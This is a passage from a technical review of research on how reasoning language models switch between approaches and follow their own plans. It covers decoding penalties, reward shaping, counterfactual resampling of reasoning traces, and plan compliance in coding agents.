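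The other limitation is that TIP penalizes switching equally whether or not the current approach can still succeed. In the invented 24 Game trace for 3, 4, 5 and 7, the first "alternatively" marks a justified switch and the second a premature one, but both get the same penalty. This matters because, in the puzzle traces that Li and colleagues followed with software, half of the steps flagged by switch words left a branch that could no longer succeed.

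Fan and colleagues give an example of how the penalty can do harm. On a problem about seating people around a circular table, the model with ordinary decoding wrote "Wait, no", corrected how it was counting the arrangements, and reached the right answer. With the penalty, it did not make this correction and got the problem wrong.

They also tested recovery from mistakes more directly. They took 50 MATH-500 problems that a 7-billion-parameter distilled model had got wrong, put the first quarter, the first half or all of the wrong trace into the prompt, and had the model answer each problem five times. Accuracy was markedly lower with TIP, which they attribute to the model having fewer chances to reconsider. Their version also penalises "wait" and "but", so the original rule might do less damage.

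The model can switch freely after 600 tokens on a thought, so a single dead end doesn't have to use many tokens. On a hard problem, dead ends can still add up. A trace that stays with 25 of them for 600 tokens each uses 15,000 tokens before it reaches anything useful, which is more than the token limit in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

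## Can only the premature switches be prevented?

TIP makes every early switch less likely, even when the current approach can no longer succeed. Two later methods are meant to be more selective. SmartSwitch has a second model score each thought as the reasoning model leaves it, and sends the reasoning model back to that thought if the score is high. SteadyThought trains the reasoning model on cases where continuing an abandoned thought led to the right answer. Both studies report higher accuracy and mostly shorter traces. But SmartSwitch's results contain irregularities that make its large gains hard to trust, and neither study shows that a reasoning model learned to recognise a promising thought.

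### When does switching pay?

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, work out when switching helps in a simplified case. A language model has $m$ approaches to a problem. It starts with approach $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and an attempt with that approach succeeds with probability $\theta_i$. After a failed attempt, the model switches to one of the other approaches at random with probability $\rho$, and otherwise tries the same one again. With two attempts, switching changes the probability of success by

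$$\Delta = \rho \sum_i f_i\,(a_i - \theta_i), \qquad f_i = \pi_i(1-\theta_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability that the model starts with approach $i$ and fails, and $a_i$ is the average success probability of the other approaches. Switching therefore helps when most failures come from approaches that are worse than the alternatives.

Suppose one approach succeeds 60% of the time and two others each succeed 10% of the time. The table gives the chance of solving the problem within two attempts, calculated from the formula.

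| After a failed first attempt | Model starts with the good approach 40% of the time | Model starts with the good approach 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always retry the same approach | 45.0% | 64.5% |
| Always switch | 50.5% | 57.3% |
| Switch only from a weak approach | 58.5% | 71.3% |

In the 40% case, there is only a 23% chance that a failed attempt used the good approach, so switching helps. In the 70% case, that chance is 51%, and switching hurts. Switching makes no difference for a model that starts with the good approach 53% of the time. It can therefore help even a model that chooses much better than chance, because a failed attempt is evidence that the approach was a bad one. Before the first attempt there is no such evidence, and choosing at random is worse than relying on the model's choice. In the 40% case, a random choice would lower the first attempt's success rate from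 30% to 27%.

The gain is proportional to $\rho$, so a penalty that lowers $\rho$ equally for every approach helps in the 70% case and does harm in the 40% case. Switching only from weak approaches is best in both cases. The model doesn't need to identify weak approaches perfectly. In the 70% case, switching helps as long as the model leaves a failed weak approach slightly more than twice as often as a failed good one.

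This calculation covers attempts that have finished and failed, whereas a premature switch often comes before the attempt has produced any result. It also gives a retry the same chance of success as the first attempt, so it leaves out the value of unfinished work. If an approach is half finished and going well, the case for staying with it is stronger than the formula implies. Choraria and colleagues did not test this part of their theory because a word like "wait" may mark either a real change of approach or only rumination.

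They did test a related choice, between making 16 independent attempts at a hard mathematics problem and using some of those attempts to refine earlier ones. Refinement raised the chance of at least one right answer for all five models with instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It lowered that chance for two of the three base models, including the base version of Qwen3-4B, which fell from 90% to 64%. Encouraging persistence may thus help one model and harm another.

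### SmartSwitch: a second model decides

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose leaves the reasoning model unchanged and works during decoding:

1. A program watches the trace for phrases such as "alternatively" or "let me try another approach".
2. When one appears, a process reward model called Universal-PRM-7B scores the thought that came before it. If the thought is longer than 200 tokens, the program splits it at paragraph breaks and uses the score of the last piece.
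3. If the score is above 0.7, the program goes back to the end of that thought and inserts a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea." The reasoning model continues from there.
4. If the score is lower, the switch goes ahead.

The program intervenes at most three times per trace.

On the AIME 2025 geometry problem where QwQ-32B abandoned the nine-point circle, the scorer rated that first thought 0.711, so SmartSwitch sent the model back to it. This time the model found the correct answer in 22,580 tokens, about 9,000 fewer than it had used to reach the wrong one.

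The table shows accuracy in percent with ordinary decoding and with SmartSwitch, followed by the changes in response length and time per problem on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues include the scorer's running time in the time per problem.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 → 40.0 | 20.0 → 36.7 | −9.9% | −33.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 → 66.7 | 30.0 → 53.3 | −2.9% | −35.3% |
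| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 → 76.7 | 43.3 → 53.3 | +2.5% | −18.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 → 76.7 | 46.7 → 66.7 | −14.2% | −19.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 → 86.7 | 63.3 → 73.3 | −5.8% | −13.9% |

These gains are far larger than TIP's. On MATH-500, where the models had less room to improve, SmartSwitch added between 0.6 and 2.0 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the inserted prompt without the scorer by having the program intervene at every switch, up to the same limit of three. On AIME 2025, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 18.9% this way, compared with 20.0% under ordinary decoding and 36.7% with SmartSwitch. This suggests that the prompt doesn't help by itself and that it matters where the prompt is inserted.

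The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of how the scorer selects switches, though. Intervening at every switch uses all three allowed interventions on the first three switches, while selecting switches by score can leave some for later in the trace. Intervening at three randomly chosen switches would be a fairer comparison. Three other process reward models brought the score to only 21.1%, 22.3% and 24.8%, so nearly all the benefit depends on one scorer. Part of its advantage may be that its context window is 32,768 tokens, while many such models are limited to about 4,000.

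### Can SmartSwitch's figures be trusted?

According to Zhang and colleagues, every accuracy score is an average over 32 responses per problem. A 30-problem exam therefore has 960 responses, and its score should equal a whole number of problems out of 30 only about one time in 32. Yet all ten AIME 2025 scores in the table are whole numbers out of 30, as are all five SmartSwitch scores on AIME 2024. All ten scores on AMC23, an easier competition with 40 problems, are whole numbers out of 40. This can't plausibly be a coincidence, but it would happen if each score came from a single run or a majority vote, or if a shared random seed made all 32 responses to a problem identical.

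None of the ordinary AIME 2024 scores, however, matches a whole number of solved problems, so Zhang and colleagues probably calculated the two sides of that comparison differently. They may have taken the ordinary scores from the models' developers, in which case test conditions could account for some of the difference in scores.

A gain of 10 points on AIME 2025 is only three problems, so it could easily be luck if the scores are from single runs. But all five models improved, by an average of 16 points, which is hard to explain by chance alone. Some of this gain could come from tuning on the test, because Zhang and colleagues chose the scorer and the rule for combining scores that did best on the AIME exams. Wang and colleagues instead tuned TIP on earlier exams and tested it on a later one.

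The results are also implausibly sensitive to the threshold. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 with a threshold of 0.70, but only 43.3% with 0.69 or 0.71, which is 12 points below ordinary decoding. All five models did best at exactly 0.70, and for three of them every other threshold tested was worse than ordinary decoding. Raising the threshold removes some interventions, so the score should move back towards that of ordinary decoding, not fall well below it.

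The worked examples offer a partial explanation. The six interventions they show have scores between 0.705 and 0.712, and a threshold of 0.71 would have rejected four of them. If most thoughts score within about a hundredth of each other, a tiny change in the threshold could change most of the decisions. But then it would be surprising for one threshold to suit five models of such different sizes, and the threshold would probably need resetting for other subjects.

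Some of the timings are also odd. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote 2.5% more tokens with SmartSwitch but took 18.7% less time, even though a second model was running. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models have the same SmartSwitch times as each other on both AIME exams (2.14 minutes per problem on one and 2.30 on the other). That looks like a copying error, or at least runs under different conditions.

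Selective intervention may still work, but the size of its benefit will remain unknown until another group repeats the experiment with a threshold fixed in advance.

### SteadyThought: training on continuations that worked

Peng and colleagues use the known answer to decide which thoughts were promising, and do so before training instead of during decoding. They first split the model's own traces into thoughts, starting a new one where a paragraph opens with a phrase such as "another approach", or where entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, is high on both sides of a paragraph break. They set the entropy threshold so that at least 80% of the breaks selected in a sample were real changes of direction.

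The model then continues each thought with words like "wait" and "but" almost blocked, in the test described earlier for measuring how many thoughts are promising. If the continuation reaches the right answer, it becomes the preferred text, $y_w$. The rejected text, $y_l$, is everything the original trace wrote after that thought. For each such pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log P(y_w \mid Q, T) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log P(y_l \mid Q, T) - \gamma\right)$$

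Here $P$ is the probability the model gives to a text that follows question $Q$ and thought $T$, $|y|$ is the text's length in tokens, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ sets the target margin. Training lowers the loss by making the continuation more likely per token than the text that followed the switch.

For the smallest model, $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 1. If the average log-probability per token is −0.4 for the continuation and −0.3 for the switch, the loss is 1.46. If training changes these to −0.3 and −1.0, the loss falls to 0.51.

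Dividing by length matters because the continuation is usually much shorter than the rejected text it is compared with. Training on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, a common method that doesn't divide by length, barely shortened the traces. Supervised fine-tuning on the continuations alone did shorten them, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 27.5% to 20.8%. The comparison with the rejected text therefore seems to have helped.

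### Shorter traces and small gains in accuracy

Peng and colleagues tested four models on MATH-500, AIME 2024, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and LiveCode (programming). The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the average change in tokens, both relative to the original model. The mathematics column excludes LiveCode.

| Model | All four tests | Mathematics only | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
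|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +1.9 | +1.5 | +3.3 | −30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 | −34.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +2.3 | +1.5 | +4.2 | −19.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.9 | +2.8 | +6.7 | −20.4% |

The token savings are large and appear on every test for every model. The accuracy gains are less certain. Peng and colleagues ran MATH-500 and GSM8K only once, LiveCode twice and AIME 2024 eight times. Eight runs of AIME produce 240 responses, and accuracy on two such sets could differ by up to about 8 points by chance, so no single AIME gain is clearly real, though all four are positive. Qwen3-8B's average gain of 4.0 points comes mostly from an 11.4-point gain on LiveCode, where its ordinary score may have been unusually low.

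Some of the improvement may also come from the limit of 14,336 tokens per response, because a model that writes less is less likely to be cut off before it answers. Qwen3-8B had failed to finish the problem with three unknown coefficients within the limit, while the trained model answered it correctly after four thoughts and 7,413 tokens. Running both versions with a much higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

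The reduction in tokens depends on how finely the entropy threshold divides the traces. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B used 30% fewer tokens and gained 2.5 points of accuracy at the chosen threshold, but used only 10% to 12% fewer tokens and gained 0.8 points at the two neighbouring ones. Unlike SmartSwitch, SteadyThought did no worse than the original model at any threshold tested. Peng and colleagues chose the threshold by how well it found switches, not by test scores.

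The training data were all mathematical, but the savings carried over to other subjects. On three sets of questions about mysteries, common sense and medicine, Qwen3-8B used 34.3% fewer tokens and gained 1.3 points, averaged over four runs.

### Does the model learn to recognise a promising thought?

In SmartSwitch, a separate model makes every decision, and the reasoning model's parameters stay the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the reasoning model to make these judgements itself, but leave that for future work. SmartSwitch assumes that a process reward model can predict from an unfinished thought whether it will lead towards a solution. Such models are usually trained to assess whether steps are correct, but a correct step can still lead to a dead end, as 3 × 7 = 21 does in the invented 24 Game trace. Li and colleagues propose triggering remedies by the state of the solution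 instead, which would avoid this problem wherever software can calculate that state.

SteadyThought changes the model, but the model could do well on the training data by becoming more persistent everywhere, without learning to tell good thoughts from bad ones. Peng and colleagues discard a thought whenever its forced continuation fails, so every remaining pair rewards continuing and none rewards a justified switch.

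It could also do well by checking its work less. The words blocked during the forced continuations include "check", "verify", "again" and "maybe", so the preferred texts express little explicit doubt. SteadyThought cut the most tokens, 63.8%, on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B already answered 95.6% of questions correctly. On questions this easy, most of the removed text was probably overthinking.

Two experiments suggest that training taught the models more than avoiding certain words. After training on English problems, Qwen3-8B used 57.6% fewer tokens on Chinese exam questions, and its accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.4%. The second experiment tested whether the trained models could still abandon a bad approach. Peng and colleagues collected first thoughts that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had judged wrong and had the models continue from them. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 20.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model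 and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B, and the continuations were about 30% shorter.

If SteadyThought had simply made the models stick with every approach, good or bad, accuracy on these problems should have fallen, so the result is good evidence against that explanation. But accuracy measures only final answers. A model that writes less after a bad start may score higher because it finishes within the token limit, even if it is no better at judging approaches.

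A direct test would measure how often the model switches away from viable approaches and from dead ends, before and after training. If the model had learned to recognise promising thoughts, switches away from viable approaches should fall much more than switches away from dead ends. Peng and colleagues report only that the total number of switches fell, including on problems the model solved both before and after training.

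### Rewards for longer thoughts

Reinforcement learning could also encourage persistence. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, come close to this with a reward that discourages short segments of reasoning. They began by comparing right and wrong traces from four open-weight models. Wrong traces had more segments, and the difference was greatest among the shortest segments.

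Their method, GRSP, splits each trace at keywords and sorts the segments into groups by length. In each group, it compares the trace's number of segments with the average for other responses to the same question. The reward becomes

$$R' = R + \alpha \sum_k w_k P_k, \qquad P_k = -\frac{n_k - \text{mean}(n_k)}{\text{std}(n_k)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for a correct answer, $n_k$ is the number of segments in length group $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight $w_k$ is largest for the shortest segments. A model can therefore raise its reward by writing fewer, longer segments.

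Song and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with two reinforcement learning algorithms. With GRSP, average accuracy was within 0.3 points of ordinary training, and responses were 1% and 6% shorter for the two algorithms. GRSP had a larger effect on the number of segments in the trace, which fell from an average of 26.7 to 21.1 with one of the algorithms.

Two other methods in the comparison, which penalised total length, instead raised the number of segments to 52 and 142, most of them very short. Song and colleagues think that these models resorted to many quick steps to keep their accuracy. A reward meant to shorten traces can therefore make them more fragmented. Such rewards are common. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), for instance, gives shorter correct responses a higher reward.

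When Song and colleagues reversed the weights, so that long segments were penalized more than short ones, accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed. With the original weights, segments grew longer over training while whole responses became shorter.

GRSP doesn't account for whether an approach was viable or whether the model completed it, so it penalizes a long dead end less than a short one. A model trained this way could learn to stay too long with approaches that can't work.

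Other training methods can encourage or discourage switching. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward for tasks with several attempts that penalises repeated answers, to encourage a new strategy after a failure. This is closer to the setting of Choraria and colleagues' formula, because the model has a failed attempt to learn from. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reducing the reward for correct responses that contain many words such as "wait" and "actually". The developers exempted mathematics and reasoning tasks in the model's thinking mode because they considered such words legitimate there.

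## Do plans written early in a trace govern later steps?

Plans affect what a model writes later, but models often fail to carry them out. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that sentences stating a plan change the final answer more than calculations do. The evidence comes from 20 traces and includes plans from any point in a trace, not only early ones. The largest study of whether models follow plans examined coding agents that received their plan in the prompt, so it reveals little about plans that models write themselves.

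### Influence and adherence

A plan influences later steps if a different plan would have changed them. Later steps adhere to a plan to the degree that they carry it out. Influence and adherence can each occur without the other, as shown by two invented traces for the 24 Game with the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 7.

In one trace, the plan is "I'll list every product of two numbers, then look for a sum." The model computes 4 × 5 = 20, then 7 − 3 = 4, and finishes with 20 + 4 = 24. It has listed only one of the six products, so adherence is low. But the plan still had influence, because the model might never have reached 20 if it had planned to start from sums.

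In the other trace, the plan is "I'll multiply two numbers, then adjust the result with the other two." The model again writes 4 × 5 = 20, 7 − 3 = 4 and 20 + 4 = 24, which matches the plan. But if this model always opens with a product, even after writing "I'll start with sums," then the plan had no influence on the steps despite complete adherence.

Researchers can measure how closely a model follows its plan by comparing the plan with the later steps, but to measure how much the plan influences those steps, they have to change it and let the model continue.

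### Resampling a trace one sentence at a time

Bogdan and colleagues worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as stating a plan, recalling a fact or calculating.

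A simple way to measure a sentence's importance is to stop the trace before and after it, force an answer each time, and compare the answers. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But a calculation may be inevitable once the model has decided to do it, and this method attributes none of the calculation's effect to that decision.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue to the end. From each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They then discarded the cases in which $T_i$ meant much the same as $S_i$, judging by a numerical measure of similarity. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

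$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Suppose 80% of continuations answer 19 and 20% answer 20 when the sentence stays, but 40% answer 19 and 60% answer 20 when the model replaces it. The sentence's importance is $0.4\ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6\ln(0.6/0.2) \approx 0.38$. The importance would be zero if replacing the sentence didn't change these percentages. A sentence that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as high as one that leads it to the right answer, because the measure doesn't account for correctness.

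Plan statements scored higher for influence than calculations and recalled facts. So did uncertainty management, a category that covers backtracking and expressions of doubt. The labelling instructions also include "proposing alternative plans" in that category, so some of its influence may come from new plans made after a thought switch.

Noise probably doesn't explain the gap between plans and calculations. Random variation inflates the estimated divergence when there are few usable continuations. This affects calculations more, because the model tends to write the same calculation again, which leaves fewer replacements with a different meaning. Correcting for the noise should therefore widen the gap.

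### Two traces in detail

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits, while the other four 6s take four each. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five 6s and gets 20. Its chance of a right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps in sentence 13, when it starts converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430, calculates that this needs 19 binary digits, identifies the conflict with its earlier 20, rechecks its work and explains the mistake.

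The most influential plan in this trace, sentence 13, replaced an earlier approach that was still viable and needed only a correction for the leading zero. Sentence 13 is therefore a premature switch by the definition used throughout, yet it greatly improved the model's chances of success.

The other problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much one sentence raises the probability of a particular later sentence, or one close to it in meaning. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points and that of a much later check on pages 440 to 449 by 12 points.

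In this case the plan influenced later steps and the model carried it out, but the answer was still wrong. The model counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it got a difference of 89 instead of 90.

### Do other methods pick out the same sentences?

Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences, and largely the same heads do so across problems. These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations.

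Disabling 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in total, cut accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%. Disabling 512 other heads in the same layers cut it to 37.3%. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, though the difference is significant only when over a quarter of all heads are disabled.

In a third method, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. This isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

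The methods agree only loosely. The rank correlation between the attention a sentence receives and its effect on later sentences under resampling was 0.22. The correlation between the effects measured by blocking attention and by resampling was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This second correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. But a correlation of 0.2 is too weak for one method to replace another. Self-checks, for example, receive a lot of attention but have low counterfactual importance.

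Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that the methods capture partly different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. They also acknowledge that a sentence's position affects how much attention it receives, and that blocking attention puts the model in conditions that did not occur in training.

### How much can 20 traces show?

The nearly 2,900 sentences in the traces all come from ten problems, so one unusual problem could affect a tenth of the data. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling and attention analyses on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and again found that plans and backtracking stood out. This supports the original finding, but the second test used the same ten problems, and both models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

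The choice of problems also guaranteed that some sentences would matter. Let $V_i$ be the chance of a right answer after sentence $i$. On average, the next sentence leaves this chance unchanged, and by the end of the trace it has reached either 0 or 1. It follows from probability theory that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i (V_i - V_{i-1})^2\Big] = V_0(1 - V_0)$$

For a problem that the model solves half the time, the squared changes add up to 0.25 on average, or about 4 percentage points per sentence if spread evenly over 144 sentences. For a problem that it solves 95% of the time, the total is 0.0475, or less than 2 points per sentence. So on easy problems, no plan can have much influence on whether the answer is right, although it may still determine how the model reaches the answer.

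Another limitation is that when the model rewrote a planning sentence, it often produced a different kind of sentence, such as a recalled fact. Much of the comparison is therefore between having a plan at that point and not having one, rather than between two different plans.

### Removing, repeating and swapping plans

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering a single step rarely had a meaningful effect when the rest of the trace was left in place. The other steps apparently contained enough information to recover the answer. This is compatible with the resampling results. Deleting the decision to convert 66666 to decimal would do little harm if the finished conversion were still there, but the model might never have done the conversion without that decision.

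A plan can also come back after researchers remove it. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up from the same research programme as *Thought Anchors*, uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is. If a model keeps returning to the same plan, the effect of replacing one statement of it understates how much the plan matters.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) gives indirect evidence that planning matters. In its experiments, a base model wrote most of the text and a reasoning model took over at a few tokens. Planning tokens made up 1.9% of the base model's own output but 33.3% of the takeovers, so reasoning models seem to differ from base models especially in how they plan. However, the comparison shows where the takeovers occurred and doesn't isolate the effect of changing a plan.

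The most direct test of an early plan's influence on later steps would be to swap it for a different plan and leave everything else the same. Researchers have edited traces in other ways, such as paraphrasing the reasoning or inserting a wrong next step (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, 2026).

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a robotics experiment that comes closer to a swap. The model receives camera images and a written instruction, writes out some reasoning and then produces robot movements. Changing which object the reasoning named, while leaving the instruction intact, hurt performance more than any of the six other edits tested. When the researchers instead corrupted the instruction and supplied the reasoning that the model had written for the correct one, the robot's actions moved back towards the intended object.

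The robot's written reasoning clearly influenced its actions. But the model writes new reasoning each time it chooses an action, so the swap tests only the immediate effect of that reasoning. In a mathematical trace, a plan may have to guide steps a hundred sentences later.

### Coding agents with a plan in the prompt

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on adherence. It analyses 21,120 runs in which language models tried to fix real software bugs using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit code and run tests. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. SWE-agent puts this plan in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, so the models didn't write it.

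Liu and colleagues measured compliance with three scores. Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order is the share whose first appearances come in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the run includes phases outside the plan. The overall score is their geometric mean:

$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

An agent that finds the bug, patches it and stops has completed two of the four phases, in the right order, with no extra ones. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall. A model that has never seen the plan would get the same score for the same behaviour, so a moderate score isn't evidence that a model is following instructions.

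Liu and colleagues tested the standard plan and seven variations, one of which was no plan at all. The table gives average compliance with the other six variations, first for runs that fixed the bug and then for runs that didn't. Each score measures compliance with the plan in that row.

| Plan in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, repeated every five steps | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
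| Reproduction removed | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Validation removed | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Existing tests added at start and end | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Final summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Patch before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |

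A model can score high without adopting a change to the plan at all. In the last row, Devstral-small scored 0.84 on successful runs, but its order score was 0.75, exactly what it would get by always reproducing the bug before patching, as in the standard plan. It apparently ignored the one changed instruction while still following most of the plan.

Much of the apparent adherence would have occurred without the plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, most of Devstral-small's runs still followed the standard sequence, with some other steps in between, and GPT-5 mini still followed part of it. The models had probably learned this sequence in training. Similarly, in the 24 Game trace, the model would have started with a product regardless of its plan.

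DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the other three models did, yet its success rate fell substantially without it. DeepSeek-V3 also did worse without the plan, while the other two models lost only a little. Without the plan, both DeepSeek models mostly navigated, patched and stopped. A plan can evidently help a model that doesn't follow it faithfully, perhaps by keeping the model from submitting a patch too early.

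### Poor plans and reminders

An incomplete plan can be worse than no plan. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests less consistently when the plan omitted only that phase than when there was no plan. The omission seems to have discouraged the models from writing tests they would otherwise have written. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, which is how it normally catches bad patches.

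DeepSeek-R1's results under the altered plans are harder to interpret because the model often wrote commands in the wrong format, which made SWE-agent end the run. This happened in 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction and in 413 when it added a final summary. These runs have low compliance because they stopped early, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would have followed the plan.

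Following a sensible plan sometimes kept an agent from fixing a bug. Without a plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. Chance explains many of these, and only 4 to 16 per model remained after Liu and colleagues accounted for variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the model had followed the plan by writing a reproduction test, but the test was wrong, and the model kept revising its patch to pass it when it should have abandoned that subgoal.

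Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Liu and colleagues suggest that an early plan has less influence as the input fills with file contents and error messages, and that reminders keep agents from drifting into side tasks such as exploring unrelated directories. But compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so if the reminders helped those models, the phase scores don't capture how.

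Compliance was also higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but the difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 mini's failed runs were, if anything, slightly more compliant. It tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and follow the whole plan on hard ones, so bug difficulty could explain this. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance shouldn't be a goal in itself, because a good agent adapts its plan to the task.

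On 31 harder bugs from SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. The agents spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching, often without reaching validation.

These rates may not carry over to reasoning traces. Developers train models to obey instructions in a prompt, but a model's own plan is just more of its own text. The standard plan also reflects long experience in software engineering, whereas a model's plan for an olympiad problem may be a guess. Qwen3-8B often failed to follow such plans in the 24 Game, leaving a reachable subgoal unfinished in nearly a third of its traces.

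### Training a model to follow its own plan

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-Execute Chain*, trained models to write a short plan and then carry it out. Their first difficulty was that the obvious way to make training examples, summarising a finished solution as a plan, can teach a model to ignore the plan and solve the problem as it always did. In such examples, the plan matches the solution perfectly but had no influence on it, because the model wrote the solution first.

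Yang and colleagues avoided this by summarising a solution into a plan, then having the model write a new solution from that plan. A judging model scored how closely each trained model followed its plans, with 0 for ignoring the plan, 0.5 for following it partly and 1 for following it strictly. The average was 0.499 after training on the original solutions and 0.998 after training on the new ones. The two sets of examples look alike, so the difference shows how much adherence depends on whether the plan or the solution was written first.

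During reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues also penalised mismatches between the plan and its execution:

$$r = -0.1\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of step titles that the plan and the execution share, and $n$ is the number of titles in the longer of the two. The penalty is zero if the titles are identical and −0.1 if none match. If the plan has six titles and the execution repeats five of them and adds none, the penalty is about −0.017.

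A step's title can match the plan even when the work under it doesn't. In one example from the paper, a tournament has twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, and step 5 of the plan is to solve an equation for the number of players. Under that title, the model instead tries three left-handed players and finds that the numbers fit. The answer is right, but eight left-handed players would also satisfy the equation, and the model doesn't give the argument needed to rule that out.

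The gains in accuracy were modest. Qwen3-8B averaged 61.5% across seven mathematics tests, compared with 60.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-4B averaged 58.4%, compared with 56.5%. Both models ran in a mode without long reasoning traces, and their responses averaged about 1,500 tokens. It's unclear whether they would follow their plans as closely in a trace ten times as long.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way carries out a flawed plan in full and can't correct it along the way. This prevents justified switches as well as premature ones. One of their remedies is to revise the plan after an execution fails. With this method, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 43.3% to 53.3%, a difference of three problems, when the model could draw on 32 candidate plans instead of 4.

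### Early doubts that don't stop the model

Models can also write down a correct judgement early and then fail to act on it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary fact from school mathematics problems, so the right response was to point out that the problem had no definite answer. They used GPT-4o to find the first paragraph of each model's reasoning that expressed doubt that the problem was solvable.

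The table gives the results for 582 altered problems from GSM8K.

| Model | Expressed doubt | First doubt (average paragraph) | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 16.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.3% | 3.9 | 24.6% |
| S1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 16.0% |

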